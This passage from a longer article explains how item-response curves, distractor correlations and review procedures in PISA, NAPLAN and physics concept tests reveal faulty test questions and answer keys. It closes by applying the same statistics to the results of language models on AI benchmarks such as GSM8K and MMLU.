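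Sadler takes the humps as evidence that students pass through these wrong ideas on the way to the right one. That is plausible, but the curves compare different students at one time rather than following the same students as they learn. Ability rose by only about 0.13 standard deviations per school year, against a spread of 0.73 within a grade, so it would take many years to follow individuals through the whole sequence. Whether students do pass through these ideas matters little for finding faulty items, because the curves look the same either way.

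### How a correlation hides the dip

The point-biserial correlation measures only the overall trend, so items with very different curves can have the same correlation. In the invented example below, 100 students fall into five groups of 20 by their score on the other items. To keep the arithmetic simple, everyone in a group has the same score, and the groups' scores are equally spaced.

| Item and option | Weakest 20 | Next 20 | Middle 20 | Next 20 | Strongest 20 | All 100 | Correlation |
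|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady item, key | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 60 | +0.43 |
| Dipping item, key | 10 | 6 | 8 | 16 | 20 | 60 | +0.43 |
| Dipping item, misconception | 4 | 12 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 31 | −0.24 |
| Dipping item, other options | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 9 | −0.35 |

The two keys have the same difficulty and the same correlation. On the dipping item, more respondents in the second and third groups choose the misconception than the key, but the misconception's correlation of −0.24 is typical of an ordinary distractor.

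If we remove the 40 strongest students, the key's correlation among the other 60 drops to −0.08 and the misconception's rises to +0.29. The item with the mistyped key in the first section had almost the same values (−0.08 and +0.27), although the key here is correct.

The ablest respondents rarely choose an answer mistakenly keyed as correct, but they choose a correctly keyed answer more often than the misconception. An analyst therefore needs curves showing how often respondents at each ability level choose each option, and enough high-ability respondents to draw them. A positive correlation for a distractor isn't unusual. *DISTRACTOR= output option counts in Tables 10, 13-15 = Yes*, a manual page for the item-analysis program Winsteps, lists a somewhat positive value as what item writers often intend for an almost correct option.

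Sadler's seasons item shows that this can happen in real classes. At the start of the course, the average ability in each grade was between −0.1 and 0.4. As ability rises, the share of students choosing the correct answer falls until about 0.4, while the share choosing the hemisphere answer grows until 1.2. In many classes, an analyst would see that only one student in eight chose the keyed answer, that its discrimination was near-zero or negative, and that a popular distractor had positive discrimination. The analyst would naturally conclude that someone had recorded the wrong letter as the key.

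Applying the usual thresholds would also remove a good part of the test. The items' correlations with the total score averaged 0.29, with a standard deviation of 0.16. If they followed a bell curve, more than a quarter of the items fell below the textbook minimum of 0.20. Sadler believes that the makers of standardised tests do use item statistics to remove such items. He cites Narode's 1987 study of college mathematics students, which found that using the most common mistakes as distractors made items harder and less discriminating. Narode also suspected that test makers remove these items. If they are right, a conventional test will contain few misconceptions of this kind.

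### Bock's nominal response model

The two-parameter IRT model treats all wrong answers alike, so it cannot show one distractor giving way to another. In 1972 R. Darrell Bock published a model that gives every option its own curve. Under this nominal response model, the probability that a respondent of ability θ chooses option k is

$$P(k \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{a_k\theta + c_k}}{\sum_j e^{a_j\theta + c_j}}$$

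An option's attraction changes with the respondent's ability at a rate a_k, called its slope. The constant c_k is the option's attraction for a respondent of average ability. The formula turns the attractions into positive numbers and divides each by their sum, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Only the differences between options' parameters affect these probabilities, so analysts usually set one option's parameters to zero.

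Take an item with a right answer, a misconception and one other wrong answer:

| Option | a | c | θ = −2 | θ = 0 | θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 2.5 | −1 | 0.2% | 9% | 72% |
| Misconception | 1 | 1 | 27% | 67% | 27% |
| Other wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 73% | 24% | 1% |

For an average respondent, the three terms are e⁻¹ = 0.37, e¹ = 2.72 and e⁰ = 1, which add up to 4.09. The probability of choosing the misconception is therefore 2.72/4.09, or 67%. The misconception is most popular at middling ability, even though its slope is positive, because rising ability first shifts respondents from the other wrong answer to the misconception and then from the misconception to the right answer.

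Differentiating the formula gives the general rule:

$$\frac{dP(k \mid \theta)}{d\theta} = P(k \mid \theta)\,\bigl(a_k - \bar{a}(\theta)\bigr)$$

Here ā(θ) is the average of all the slopes, weighted by how popular each option is at that ability. An option gains support while its slope is above this average. *Motivations for using the item response theory nominal response model* (Smith and Bendjilali, 2022) shows that the average always rises with ability, because its rate of change is a variance, which cannot be negative. A curve can therefore turn only once, from rising to falling. The option with the largest slope rises throughout, the one with the smallest falls throughout, and any option in between rises and then falls. In the example, the misconception peaks at θ = 0.24, where ā passes 1.

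The plain model therefore cannot produce Sadler's dip, in which the key's curve first falls and then rises. Sadler's version can, because it divides the "don't know" class among the options in proportions that it estimates separately. An analyst who fits the plain model to data with a real dip will get a smoothly rising curve for the key and may never notice the dip, so the raw shares are worth plotting too.

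Smith and Bendjilali estimated the slopes and constants for question 14 of the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation (FMCE), a 47-question mechanics test. They used 22,263 sets of answers from 14,200 students, some of whom took the test both before and after a physics course. The correct answer has a slope of 1.73. The most common wrong answer, which accounts for 58.5% of the responses, has a slope of −0.35 and a very large constant of 3.97. With the estimates for all eight options, the formula predicts that 21% of respondents choose this wrong answer at θ = −2, 86% at θ = 0 and 20% at θ = 2. It predicts that almost none choose the correct answer at θ = −2, 5% at θ = 0 and 75% at θ = 2.

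### What larger physics samples show

The humps also appear outside astronomy and across different sets of classrooms. Stewart, Drury and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the relation of correct knowledge and misconceptions using the nominal response model*, analysed answers to the Force Concept Inventory, another mechanics test whose wrong options are based on research into students' ideas. Their three samples of 9,606, 4,360 and 1,439 university physics students came from institutions with very different average scores. Many of the wrong answers were most popular among students with middling scores, which was the main reason the team chose Bock's model.

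They did not give the model the correct answers, but its ability estimates had a correlation of 0.99 with those from ordinary right-or-wrong scoring. Smith, Kazmi and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing item response theory models for ranking incorrect response options*, also applied the model to the FMCE without specifying the key, and the correct option had the largest slope on every item in every data set they tried. An analyst without the answer keys to these tests could have reconstructed them from the responses. This is a much stronger result than that of the provisional-key method in the first section, which relied on other items with trustworthy keys.

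The method still needs some outside knowledge. Reversing the sign of every slope and every ability leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the answers alone cannot show which end of the scale is the competent one. Smith, Louis and colleagues (2019) found in *Quantitatively ranking incorrect responses to multiple-choice questions using item response theory* that the estimates for the FMCE sometimes came out reversed, with correct answers indicating poor understanding, and they specified the key in advance to prevent this. Knowing the answers to a few easy items would settle the direction. The method would not help with a question like the PSAT pyramid, where it would probably have picked seven.

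A simpler method is to plot the share of students choosing each option against the total score. Richardson, Smith and Walter (2021), in *Replicating analyses of item response curves*, did this for 6,584 American students who took the FMCE before instruction. On question 17, the most common wrong answer fits the belief that the total force on an object is proportional to its velocity, and it too is most popular among students with middling scores. The plots require only a spreadsheet, whereas fitting Bock's model to this test would require 7,220 students under a common rule of thumb of ten respondents per parameter. But most of these students scored below 40%, so the high-score end of each curve is based on few people.

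The curves largely matched those from an earlier study of American students. That study also compared the Americans with students in Japan and found that most curves were similar. One exception was a set of questions about a coin tossed in the air, which the Japanese students found harder, although they did as well as the Americans on questions with the same structure about a toy car on a ramp. The researchers suggested that children in Japan have less experience of flipping coins. An item can therefore look unusually hard in one population for reasons that have little to do with the subject or the answer key.

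### Ranking the wrong answers

If able students choose different wrong answers from weak students, the slopes should show which wrong answers are closest to correct. In a 2019 study, Smith and colleagues ranked every wrong answer on the FMCE using 12,388 sets of responses. They used the two-parameter model for the chance of being right and Bock's model for the choice among the wrong options. On question 19, the most common wrong answer made up 52% of responses and the highest-ranked one only 3%. That ranking held up in later analyses, and students chose the 3% option more often after instruction than before, so choosing it may be a sign of progress.

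Most of the rankings were less stable. When Smith and colleagues compared this data set in 2024 with a second one of 9,875 response sets, the order of the wrong answers differed on most items. On question 17, the best wrong answer in one data set was the worst in the other. On seven items, the most common wrong answer ranked first among the wrong answers in one data set and last, or tied for last, in the other. They tried leaving out rarely chosen options until the rankings agreed, but on 22 of the 47 items this left only one wrong answer, so there was nothing to rank. In an earlier conference talk, *Consistency of item response theory results between data sets*, Trevor Smith had reported that the rankings were consistent across two large data sets. The 2024 comparison is much more detailed and safer to rely on.

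Rare options explain some of the disagreement. If only a few dozen people choose an option, each person's ability has a large effect on the option's slope. This accounts for question 19, where the whole difference comes from two options with less than 1% of the responses each. Rare options cannot explain all of the disagreement, since the most common wrong answers moved as well. For someone looking for faulty items, the option with the largest slope deserves attention, but the order of the options below it may change in a second sample.

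### Misconceptions that run across items

All of these rankings assume a single scale of ability, and Smith's conference talk also reported that a single scale is inadequate for the FMCE. A false belief usually affects several items at once. Newton's third law says that two colliding vehicles exert equal forces on each other, but many students think that the heavier one exerts more force, or that the moving one does. These beliefs can cancel out when a small, fast car hits a large, slow truck, as in one FMCE question. Richardson and colleagues mention that some students may think the truck's greater mass offsets the car's greater speed and conclude, correctly, that the forces are equal. Like the PSAT students who reached five by miscounting, they would get the point despite bad reasoning.

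Stewart and colleagues fitted a model with a second dimension to answers on the Force Concept Inventory, and that dimension mostly captured misconceptions about Newton's third law. The students then fell into three groups. One group reasoned mostly as Newton did but kept some misconceptions. The other two did not reason that way, and one held the third-law misconceptions strongly while the other held them weakly. The same three groups appeared at all three institutions, and their relative sizes could explain the differences in average score between institutions. Two students with the same low score may be wrong in different ways, which a single number for ability cannot show.

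*A multidimensional Bayesian IRT method for discovering misconceptions from concept test data* (2025) takes this further. Each respondent has a position on several scales, and each option has a slope on every one of them, so the exponent in Bock's formula becomes

$$a_{k1}\theta_1 + a_{k2}\theta_2 + \dots + a_{kD}\theta_D + c_k$$

Distractors on different items that appeal to the same students then have large slopes on the same scale, without anyone having to label them in advance. Applied to about 10,000 students' answers to the Force Concept Inventory, the method produced one general scale that closely follows the test score and thirteen narrower ones that each involve a smaller set of distractors. The paper examines two of the thirteen and finds that they fit known misconceptions about mechanics. The other eleven might be misconceptions too, but they could also come from something like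 trouble reading graphs or misunderstanding the questions, and a person has to read the distractors to find out.

Several distractors in one item can also express the same misconception. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) proposes a measure of how concentrated students' wrong answers are on the FMCE, and compares items with one, two or three distractors that express the same false belief. Splitting a belief across distractors can hide it from anyone who looks only at the most popular answer. If 60% of respondents hold a false belief and divide evenly among three options, each option gets 20%, and a right answer chosen by 30% is the most popular.

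### An odd curve in a chemistry test

Option curves can also expose a fault in the item itself. In *Using distractor-driven standards-based multiple-choice assessments and Rasch modeling*, Herrmann-Abell and DeBoer gave 91 chemistry items to 13,360 American students from middle school to college. Wind and Gale (2015) explain in *Diagnostic Opportunities Using Rasch Measurement* that Herrmann-Abell and DeBoer first estimated each student's ability with the Rasch model, an IRT model in which items differ only in difficulty. They then plotted the share of students choosing each option against ability. On some items, the misconceptions faded one after another as ability rose, much as in Sadler's seasons item. On one item, a distractor's curve had such an odd shape that they looked for a fault in the item and found one.

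The items had already gone through a procedure meant to ensure that they matched the curriculum and measured what they should, but the fault remained and showed up in a distractor's curve. The Rasch model uses only right-or-wrong scores, so an analyst who relied on it alone would not have seen the curve's shape. If a distractor's curve levels off or rises again towards the top of the scale, able students may be reading the question in a way that the writer didn't expect, and someone should ask them why they chose that answer.

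Reading the curves this way was fairly safe because the researchers knew the science and had tested many people who also knew it. About 5,400 of the 22,263 answers to FMCE question 14 were correct, which is plenty to show the correct answer becoming more popular than the misconception as ability rises. Sadler had far fewer people at the top and brought in Harvard astronomers. If a sample includes no one past the peak of the misconception's curve, the misconception becomes more popular with ability throughout the sample, just as the right answer would.

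## How large school testing programmes review flagged questions

A researcher can look at every curve for a 47-item test, but a programme that sets more than a hundred items in dozens of languages needs fixed rules for deciding which ones people should look at. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, compares 15-year-olds in mathematics, reading and science through the Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA), which has published its rules in some detail. PISA's analysts call a flagged item "dodgy" and ask the countries concerned to look for a cause before anyone decides what to do with it.

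### PISA's thresholds

The analysts first process each country's answers separately. The table shows the criteria for flagging an item in two PISA cycles, according to the OECD's *PISA 2003 Technical Report* (2005) and *PISA 2012 Technical Report* (2014).

| Reason for a flag | 2003 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| The key discriminates weakly | correlation below 0.25 | correlation below 0.20 |
| The key attracts weaker students | covered by the rule above | correlation below −0.05, if at least 15 students chose it |
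| A distractor attracts abler students | correlation above 0.05, if at least 10 students chose it | correlation above 0.05, if at least 15 students chose it |
| Students with partial credit are no abler than students with less credit | yes | yes, if at least 15 students got each score |
| The item is much easier or harder than in other countries | yes | yes |
| The answers fit the IRT model badly | no | fit index below 0.8 or above 1.2 |
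| The difficulty has changed since the previous cycle | yes | no |

The lower 2012 threshold for the key is not necessarily more lenient than the 2003 one, because it applies to the correlation with the rest score, which leaves out the item itself. The 2003 index included the item's own point, which inflates the correlation. The inflation could be considerable where a student answered only one half-hour block in a subject, since each block of the 2003 test was meant to hold about 12 items.

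The fit index compares students' results on an item with what the model predicts from their ability. A value of 1 is ideal. An item with a value above 1.2 separates able from weak students less sharply than the model predicts, and one with a value below 0.8 separates them more sharply.

Each country received a plot of its item difficulties against the international ones and a list of the items that differed by more than 0.65 on the Rasch scale. If a student had a 50% chance of answering an item correctly at its international difficulty, an extra 0.65 of difficulty would lower that chance to 34%. In the OECD's sample plot, the worst item is 1.43 harder than it is internationally, which would lower the same student's chance to 19%.

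In another sample item, 124 of 247 students chose the key, C. The key's correlation was 0.18 and the item's fit index was 1.29, and each value triggered a flag. Option D had a correlation of +0.10, double the limit for a distractor, but it wasn't flagged because fewer than 15 students chose it. The 15-student minimum prevents a few lucky guessers from triggering a flag, but it also prevents a flag when very few students know the right answer.

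### One country or many

The national centres saw, next to each flag, how many other countries had the same one. If fewer than ten did, the OECD strongly recommended that the centre recheck the translation, the printing in every test booklet, and whether the item suited the country. If many did, the problem was probably in the source text that all the countries had translated.

Dozens of teams translate the same item independently, so a fault introduced by one team stands out when results are compared across countries. An examiner with a single class can't make this comparison. It would have been little help with the PSAT pyramid question, though, because an item behaves the same way in every country if students everywhere make the same mistake as the test writers.

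In 2003, staff of the consortium that ran PISA reviewed the flagged items and discussed the doubtful ones with the countries' project managers. They deleted two items in every country, which left 165. They deleted another 22 items only in particular countries. These deletions made up 28 of some 6,800 combinations of item and country, or 0.4%.

Where an item was deleted often suggests the cause. One reading item, R055Q03, was deleted from the German version in all seven places that used it: Germany, Austria, Liechtenstein and the German-speaking parts of Switzerland, Belgium, Luxembourg and Italy. The OECD's list doesn't give the reason, but a fault in the German wording is much more likely than seven separate accidents. Six more deletions applied only to certain language versions within a country. In Iceland one item was deleted from booklet 4 only, and in Denmark one was deleted from booklet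 7 only. The same items appeared in other booklets, so a printing error is the natural guess.

### Deleting an item or giving it its own curve

In 2003, the OECD allowed three remedies for a flagged item in PISA. PISA could delete the item everywhere, usually when it worked badly in more than ten countries. It could treat the item as if one country had never received it. Or, if the item worked well within each country but was unusually hard or easy in some, PISA could estimate a separate difficulty for those countries. Under the last two remedies, the item no longer helps to compare the affected country with others, but an item with a separate difficulty still helps to compare students within that country. The remedies did not include changing the answer key to the option with the best statistics.

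Since 2015 PISA has relied mainly on separate estimates. As the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report* (2023) explains, the analysts start with one curve per item for everybody and measure how far each group, meaning one language in one country, departs from it:

$$RMSD_g = \sqrt{\int \left[p_g^{obs}(\theta) - p_g^{exp}(\theta)\right]^2 f_g(\theta)\,d\theta}$$

Here $p_g^{obs}$ is the share of group g that answers correctly at ability θ, $p_g^{exp}$ is the share that the common curve predicts, and $f_g$ is the distribution of ability in the group. When the RMSD is too large, the group gets its own difficulty and discrimination for that item. Squaring the differences keeps positive and negative ones from cancelling. This is useful because a wrong answer key can make weaker students do better than predicted and stronger students do worse. If the weaker half of a group does 10 percentage points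 better and the stronger half 10 points worse, the plain average of the differences is zero, but the RMSD is 0.10.

The OECD argues that separate curves reduce measurement error without introducing bias, unlike deleting the item or forcing a bad fit. This is reasonable for a survey of populations, but a separate curve can also hide a fault that nobody has identified. If a mistranslation leaves two defensible answers, the new curve will probably be rather flat and the item will count for little, but students who chose the one not in the answer key will still be marked wrong. This is acceptable in PISA because it doesn't issue scores to individual students. The College Board does issue them, so it could not have handled Daniel Lowen's answer this way.

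People still look at the items. In 2022, PISA's analysts computed the classical statistics for each country and language, partly to detect flaws and scoring errors, and sent them to the countries for comment. Specialists also review items much earlier. For the 2018 test, national reading experts reviewed all the items during development, and their ratings and comments guided the revisions and final selection, according to the OECD's *Are PISA reading scores comparable across countries and languages?* Early review lets a country fix a bad translation before students take the test, since a later fix helps only the next cycle.

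### Checking before the scores go out

Australia's National Assessment Program – Literacy and Numeracy (NAPLAN) tests over a million students a year in Years 3, 5, 7 and 9, and does produce individual results. The *NAPLAN 2016 Technical report* (2016), from the national curriculum and assessment authority, ACARA, describes a two-stage analysis. ACARA's contractors first analyse the items on a sample of students and use the results to build the score tables for the reports to parents, then analyse the full data. An item that fails the first analysis can therefore be removed before any family receives a score, whereas ETS had to correct hundreds of thousands of scores it had already issued.

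NAPLAN's analysts compare groups of students within Australia. They check whether students of equal ability do equally well on each item, comparing boys with girls, Indigenous students with non-Indigenous students, and students with a language background other than English with other students. A gap suggests that the item depends on something besides the skill it is meant to measure, such as knowing an unfamiliar word.

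Distractor statistics are available only for multiple-choice items. The 2016 Year 3 reading test had 36 such items out of 38, but students wrote out all 25 spelling answers, so the spelling items had no distractors.

### How much of a flag is chance

Any correlation from a sample of students is partly luck. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek give the usual formula for testing one:

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}}$$

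Here r is the correlation and n is the number of respondents. When r is near zero, t is roughly r times √n, so the standard error of r is about 1/√n. If the true correlation were zero, a t beyond about ±2 would arise by chance one time in twenty. The table applies this to a key with a correlation of −0.15.

| Answers to the item | Standard error | t for r = −0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.18 | −0.8 |
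| 154 | 0.08 | −1.9 |
| 400 | 0.05 | −3.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.02 | −8.3 |

With 30 respondents, a value of −0.15 is very weak evidence, because the true value could easily be +0.15. With 3,000, the true value is almost certainly negative, and someone should read the question. The second row gives the number of answers per item that PISA drew from each country in 2012 to set its international scale.

A fixed threshold therefore produces more false flags in small samples. If a distractor's true correlation is −0.05, slightly on the right side of zero, it has about a 6% chance of measuring above +0.05 and being flagged with 247 answers, as in the OECD's sample item. With 1,258 answers, the chance is about one in 5,000. A hundred such distractors would produce about six false flags in the smaller sample and probably none in the larger one.

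These figures are a little optimistic for PISA, because 1/√n assumes that the respondents are independent. PISA samples schools and then students within them (typically 42 from each of 150 schools in 2022), and students at the same school tend to resemble each other. The rule is also unreliable for options that few students choose. In a sample item from 2003 with 1,258 answers, one distractor had a correlation of −0.07 and a t of −2.3, which looks significant, but only eight students chose it.

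PISA's adaptive tests create another problem. They give hard items mostly to strong students and easy items mostly to weak ones, so an analyst would see only part of each item's curve. In 2022, PISA gave a quarter of students a mathematics test that did not adapt to their answers, and it gave some students reading questions that did not match their level. This produced at least 250 answers to every item in every country, from students across the whole range of ability.

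### Six criteria for 910 pilot items

The choice of statistic can matter as much as the size of the sample. Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek tried six criteria on 910 pilot items for an English test for teenage learners. Just over 400 students answered each three-option item. The aim was to find 360 good items, but only 336 met all six criteria. For each criterion, the table counts the items that failed only that one, first with all six in use and then without the chi-square test.

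| Criterion | Sole reason for rejection, six criteria | Sole reason, without chi-square |
|---|---|---|
| The key's correlation is at least 0.30 | 11 | 100 |
| Each distractor's correlation, by Attali and Fraenkel's formula, is below −0.10 | 0 | 1 |
| Chi-square is significant for every option | 248 | – |
| The key's choosers average at least 5 points more than any distractor's, and average scores differ significantly across the options | 0 | 3 |
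| Each distractor attracts at least 10% of the bottom group | 10 | 30 |
| No distractor attracts a third or more of the top group | 4 | 19 |

The second and fourth criteria are nearly interchangeable. They rejected 133 and 139 items, including the same 129. The chi-square test gave different results from all the other criteria. It divides the students into five groups by score, counts how many in each group chose an option, and checks whether the counts vary between groups by more than chance would explain. The counts for one distractor fell steadily from the weakest group to the strongest (26, 24, 22, 16 and 14), and its Attali–Fraenkel correlation was a satisfactory −0.31. But its chi-square was only 5.25, well short of the required 9.49, so the test rejected the item.

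The test's main flaw is that it ignores the order of the groups. Shuffling the five counts leaves chi-square at 5.25. Yet most of the evidence here lies in the order. A test for only a steady rise or fall gives 5.02 on the same counts, where 3.84 is enough for significance. The result also depends on how popular an option is. Halving all the counts halves chi-square, although the pattern is the same. Each item also had three chances to fail, since all three options had to pass.

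The chi-square test also does not check the direction of the slope. If an item's key is mistyped, the lines for the recorded answer and the correct answer can both be steep, so the strictest of the six criteria could pass the item that an analyst most wants to catch.

Malec and Krzemińska-Adamek dropped the chi-square test and the comparison of averages, and tightened the limit for distractors to −0.15. The revised criteria rejected 345 items and left 565, from which they chose 360 by difficulty. They had enough items to lose some good ones, but they still insist that statistics should come second to a careful reading of the questions. Their last criterion, for instance, would reject many of Sadler's astronomy items.

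### Why the programmes don't change keys automatically

A simple program that replaced each key with the option that has the highest correlation would probably have kept the wrong key on the pyramid question. In many classes, it would also have replaced the correct key on Sadler's seasons item.

Changing the answer key would often be the wrong repair even when the question is faulty. Nearly half of the questions that the Bangkok medical school corrected had more than one right answer, and switching the key from one right answer to another would only change which students were wrongly marked down. A blurred diagram or a mistranslated word may leave a question with no right answer. These faults can produce similar statistics, but the remedy depends on the fault.

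A question flagged in one country first needs a reviewer who can compare the translation with the source text, while one flagged in thirty countries needs a reviewer who knows the subject. The OECD quotes a textbook table that recommends "definitely discard" for questions with negative discrimination, but PISA itself checks how many countries share the problem and consults people who know the language and the schools before deciding. In 2003, most of the questions PISA dropped were dropped in only one country.

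## Nine AI benchmarks reviewed by specialists

PISA's analysts check every item in every round of the test, but people run models on most AI benchmarks for years without going back to check whether the questions are sound. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used the results of dozens of language models to pick 50 suspicious items from each of nine benchmarks, and then had reviewers read them.

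Faulty items matter most when models have similar scores. GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school word problems that leading models answer almost perfectly. In one comparison, removing its faulty items moved DeepSeek-R1 from the third-lowest score among the models to the second-highest.

Researchers had treated models as respondents before. In *Evaluation Examples are not Equally Informative* (2021), Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues applied IRT to SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages. They found far more annotation errors among items with negative discrimination and among items whose results the IRT model predicted wrongly, according to *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). *Annotation Error Detection* (2022), a review of ways to find wrong labels in language data, also covered IRT.

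### Why a negative correlation should not occur

The analysis starts from the usual table of results, with models in place of students. A cell contains 1 if the model's answer matched the key and 0 otherwise. The results come from HELM, a public leaderboard run at Stanford University. Unlike an examiner's table, this one doesn't record which wrong answer a model gave, so an analyst can see that able models miss an item, but not whether they all gave the same wrong answer.

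Truong and colleagues derive their test from developers' usual practice of summarising a model by its mean benchmark score. They assume this practice is justified in the sense that the total score is a sufficient statistic for ability, so once we know a model's total, we learn nothing more about its ability from which items it got right. They also assume that among models of equal ability, success on one item doesn't make success on another more likely.

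Now compare two sets of results that differ on only two items. In one, the model gets item j right and item k wrong, and in the other it gets k right and j wrong. Both have the same total. If the total contains all the information about ability, the first pattern must be the same number of times as likely as the second for weak and strong models alike. Write $P_j(\theta)$ for the chance that a model of ability θ gets item j right. The other items cancel, which leaves

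$$\frac{P_j(\theta)}{1-P_j(\theta)}\cdot\frac{1-P_k(\theta)}{P_k(\theta)} = \text{constant}$$

So the odds of getting j right are a fixed multiple of the odds of getting k right, whatever the model's ability. With a suitable choice of scale for θ, this gives the Rasch model:

$$P_j(\theta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b_j)}}$$

It is the two-parameter model from the first section with the same slope for every item. Every curve rises with ability, so an AI model with a better than average chance on one item also has a better than average chance on the others. Suppose the weaker half of the AI models have a 50% chance on item j and a 20% chance on item k, and the stronger half have 80% and 50%. The odds of answering j correctly are four times the odds for k in both halves. On average, 25% of the AI models get both items right, compared with 23% if the two results were unrelated. The same reasoning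 applies to every pair of items, and therefore to an item and the total score, so none of these correlations can be negative except by chance in a small sample.

The last step works for any set of curves that rise with ability, including those of the four-parameter IRT model, which can level off below 100%. It doesn't need the Rasch model's assumption of equal slopes, which is unrealistic.

A negative correlation that isn't due to chance therefore means that one of the assumptions is false. Either the item is faulty, or the total score is a poor summary of what the models can do. We can't tell which from the correlation alone. The argument also doesn't help detect errors like the one in the PSAT pyramid question, where the wrong key probably had a rising curve.

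### Three statistics that are nearly two

The first statistic is the tetrachoric correlation. Take 100 models and two items:

| | Item k right | Item k wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Item j right | 50 | 10 |
| Item j wrong | 20 | 20 |

The ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros is 0.36. Its possible range depends on how hard the two items are, which makes pairs difficult to compare. The tetrachoric correlation instead assumes that each item has an underlying bell-shaped scale of performance, that a model gets the item right when it passes a threshold on that scale, and that the two scales together follow a bivariate normal distribution. It is the correlation between the scales that would produce the four counts, here about 0.55. Reversing all the marks on item k would change it to −0.55. Truong and colleagues average each item's tetrachoric correlations with all the other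 items and treat the items with the lowest averages as the most suspicious.

The method becomes unstable when a cell of the table is empty, which happens often on easy benchmarks. If three models miss item j and three different models miss item k, no model misses both, and the estimate goes to −1 even though only six models missed either item.

The second statistic is the item scalability coefficient, which adds up an item's covariances with all the others and compares the sum with what chance would produce:

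$$Z_j = \sqrt{n-1}\;\frac{\sum_{k\neq j}\mathrm{Cov}(X_j,X_k)}{\sqrt{\sum_{k\neq j}\mathrm{Var}(X_j)\,\mathrm{Var}(X_k)}}$$

Here $X_j$ is the column of ones and zeros for item j, and n is the number of models. The third statistic is the correlation between the item and the total score. On a benchmark of several hundred items, this is almost the same as the correlation with the rest score.

The second and third statistics should rank the items in almost the same order. The sum of an item's covariances with all the other items equals its covariance with the rest score, so the two formulas have the same numerator, apart from the constant factor. On a long benchmark, their denominators also differ by nearly the same factor for every item.

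### Searching for 88 known faults in GSM8K

To test the statistics, Truong and colleagues needed a benchmark with known faults, so they used GSM8K-Platinum, a corrected version of GSM8K. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) describe how they made such corrections. They gave each question to several leading models and read every question that at least one model got wrong. They then corrected any wrong answer keys and dropped badly written questions. One GSM8K problem, for instance, begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls".

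In a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, Vendrow and colleagues dropped 26 and corrected the answer key for one, so nearly all the faults they found were in the wording. The true number of faults may be higher, because nobody read the questions on which every model agreed with the key. This search would miss an ambiguous question that all the models interpreted as the writer did, or a wrong answer in the key that every model also gave.

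The GSM8K test used results from 90 models on 997 items, 88 of which were invalid according to the GSM8K-Platinum labels. (That is 8.8%, though Truong and colleagues and the Stanford AI Lab, in its summary of the work, put the error rate at about 5%.) Truong and colleagues ranked the items by each statistic and counted how many of the 88 a reviewer would find by reading down the list.

All three statistics did clearly better than two simpler measures, the variance of the results and Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement). The variance of an item's results is p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answer it correctly, so it depends only on the item's difficulty and not on which models get it right.

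Many of the faulty items were near the top of the three statistics' rankings, with fewer further down, and no single statistic found them all. Items flagged by all three were more often faulty than items flagged by at least one, but included fewer of the faults. Some misses are to be expected, because an ambiguous question's correlations look normal if able models mostly choose the writer's interpretation.

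*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue, 2026) compared many more statistics on three sets of HELM results. The table gives the chance that each statistic ranks a randomly chosen faulty item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing would give 0.50.

| Statistic | High school mathematics | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects |
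|---|---|---|---|
| Average ordinary correlation with other items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 |
| Average tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 |
| Item scalability coefficient | 0.788 | 0.871 | 0.871 |
| Correlation with the rest score | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 |
| Slope in the two-parameter IRT model | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 |
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 |

As expected from their formulas, the scalability coefficient and the rest-score correlation give almost identical results. The choice of statistic hardly matters on GSM8K. It matters more on the high school mathematics items, where the tetrachoric correlation does worse than the ordinary one. But that comparison may depend on very few faulty questions, since Vendrow and colleagues found only two among the set's 270.

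The last row is the method Hardy and colleagues propose. For each pair of items, it finds the rising function of one item's results that best predicts the other's, calculates the share of variance that this function explains, and adds a plus or minus sign for the direction of the relationship. An item's score is the average over all its pairs. Hardy and colleagues attribute the method's success partly to its ability to capture curved relationships, but this cannot be the reason on right-or-wrong items. Those items have only two possible values, so the relationship between them cannot curve, and for a positively related pair the new coefficient is the square of the ordinary correlation. The method may still be worth using for items with partial credit.

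### What the reviewers found

For the main review, Truong and colleagues used the tetrachoric correlation to choose 50 questions from each benchmark. Three of the benchmarks, and the mixture of five subjects, come from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Reviewer | Typical faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90 | 997 | Psychologist specialising in mathematics assessment | Compound growth treated as linear; correct answers marked wrong |
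| MMLU high school mathematics | 79 | 271 | The same psychologist | Missing equations; several equivalent answers |
| AIR-Bench (AI safety) | 41 | 5,693 | One of its original authors | Slang that obscures the request; uneven grading |
| ThaiExam | 40 | 560 | Native Thai speaker | Keys that depend on cultural norms; scanning errors |
| MedQA | 91 | 998 | Two licensed medical professionals | Missing clinical details; options too similar |
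| MMLU clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | The same two professionals | Rankings that vary by place and year; wrong keys |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 | 261 | The same two professionals | Missing photographs; contradictory clues |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 91 | 500 | Checked against public sources such as Wikipedia | Wrong keys |
| Five MMLU subjects | 79 | 565 | Checked against public sources | References to missing questions; lost or shifted options |

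On the benchmark with the most confirmed faults, reviewers agreed that 42 of the 50 items were faulty, a precision of 84%. This was the highest of the nine results, but Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) reports it as though it applied to all nine benchmarks, which overstates what the method achieved.

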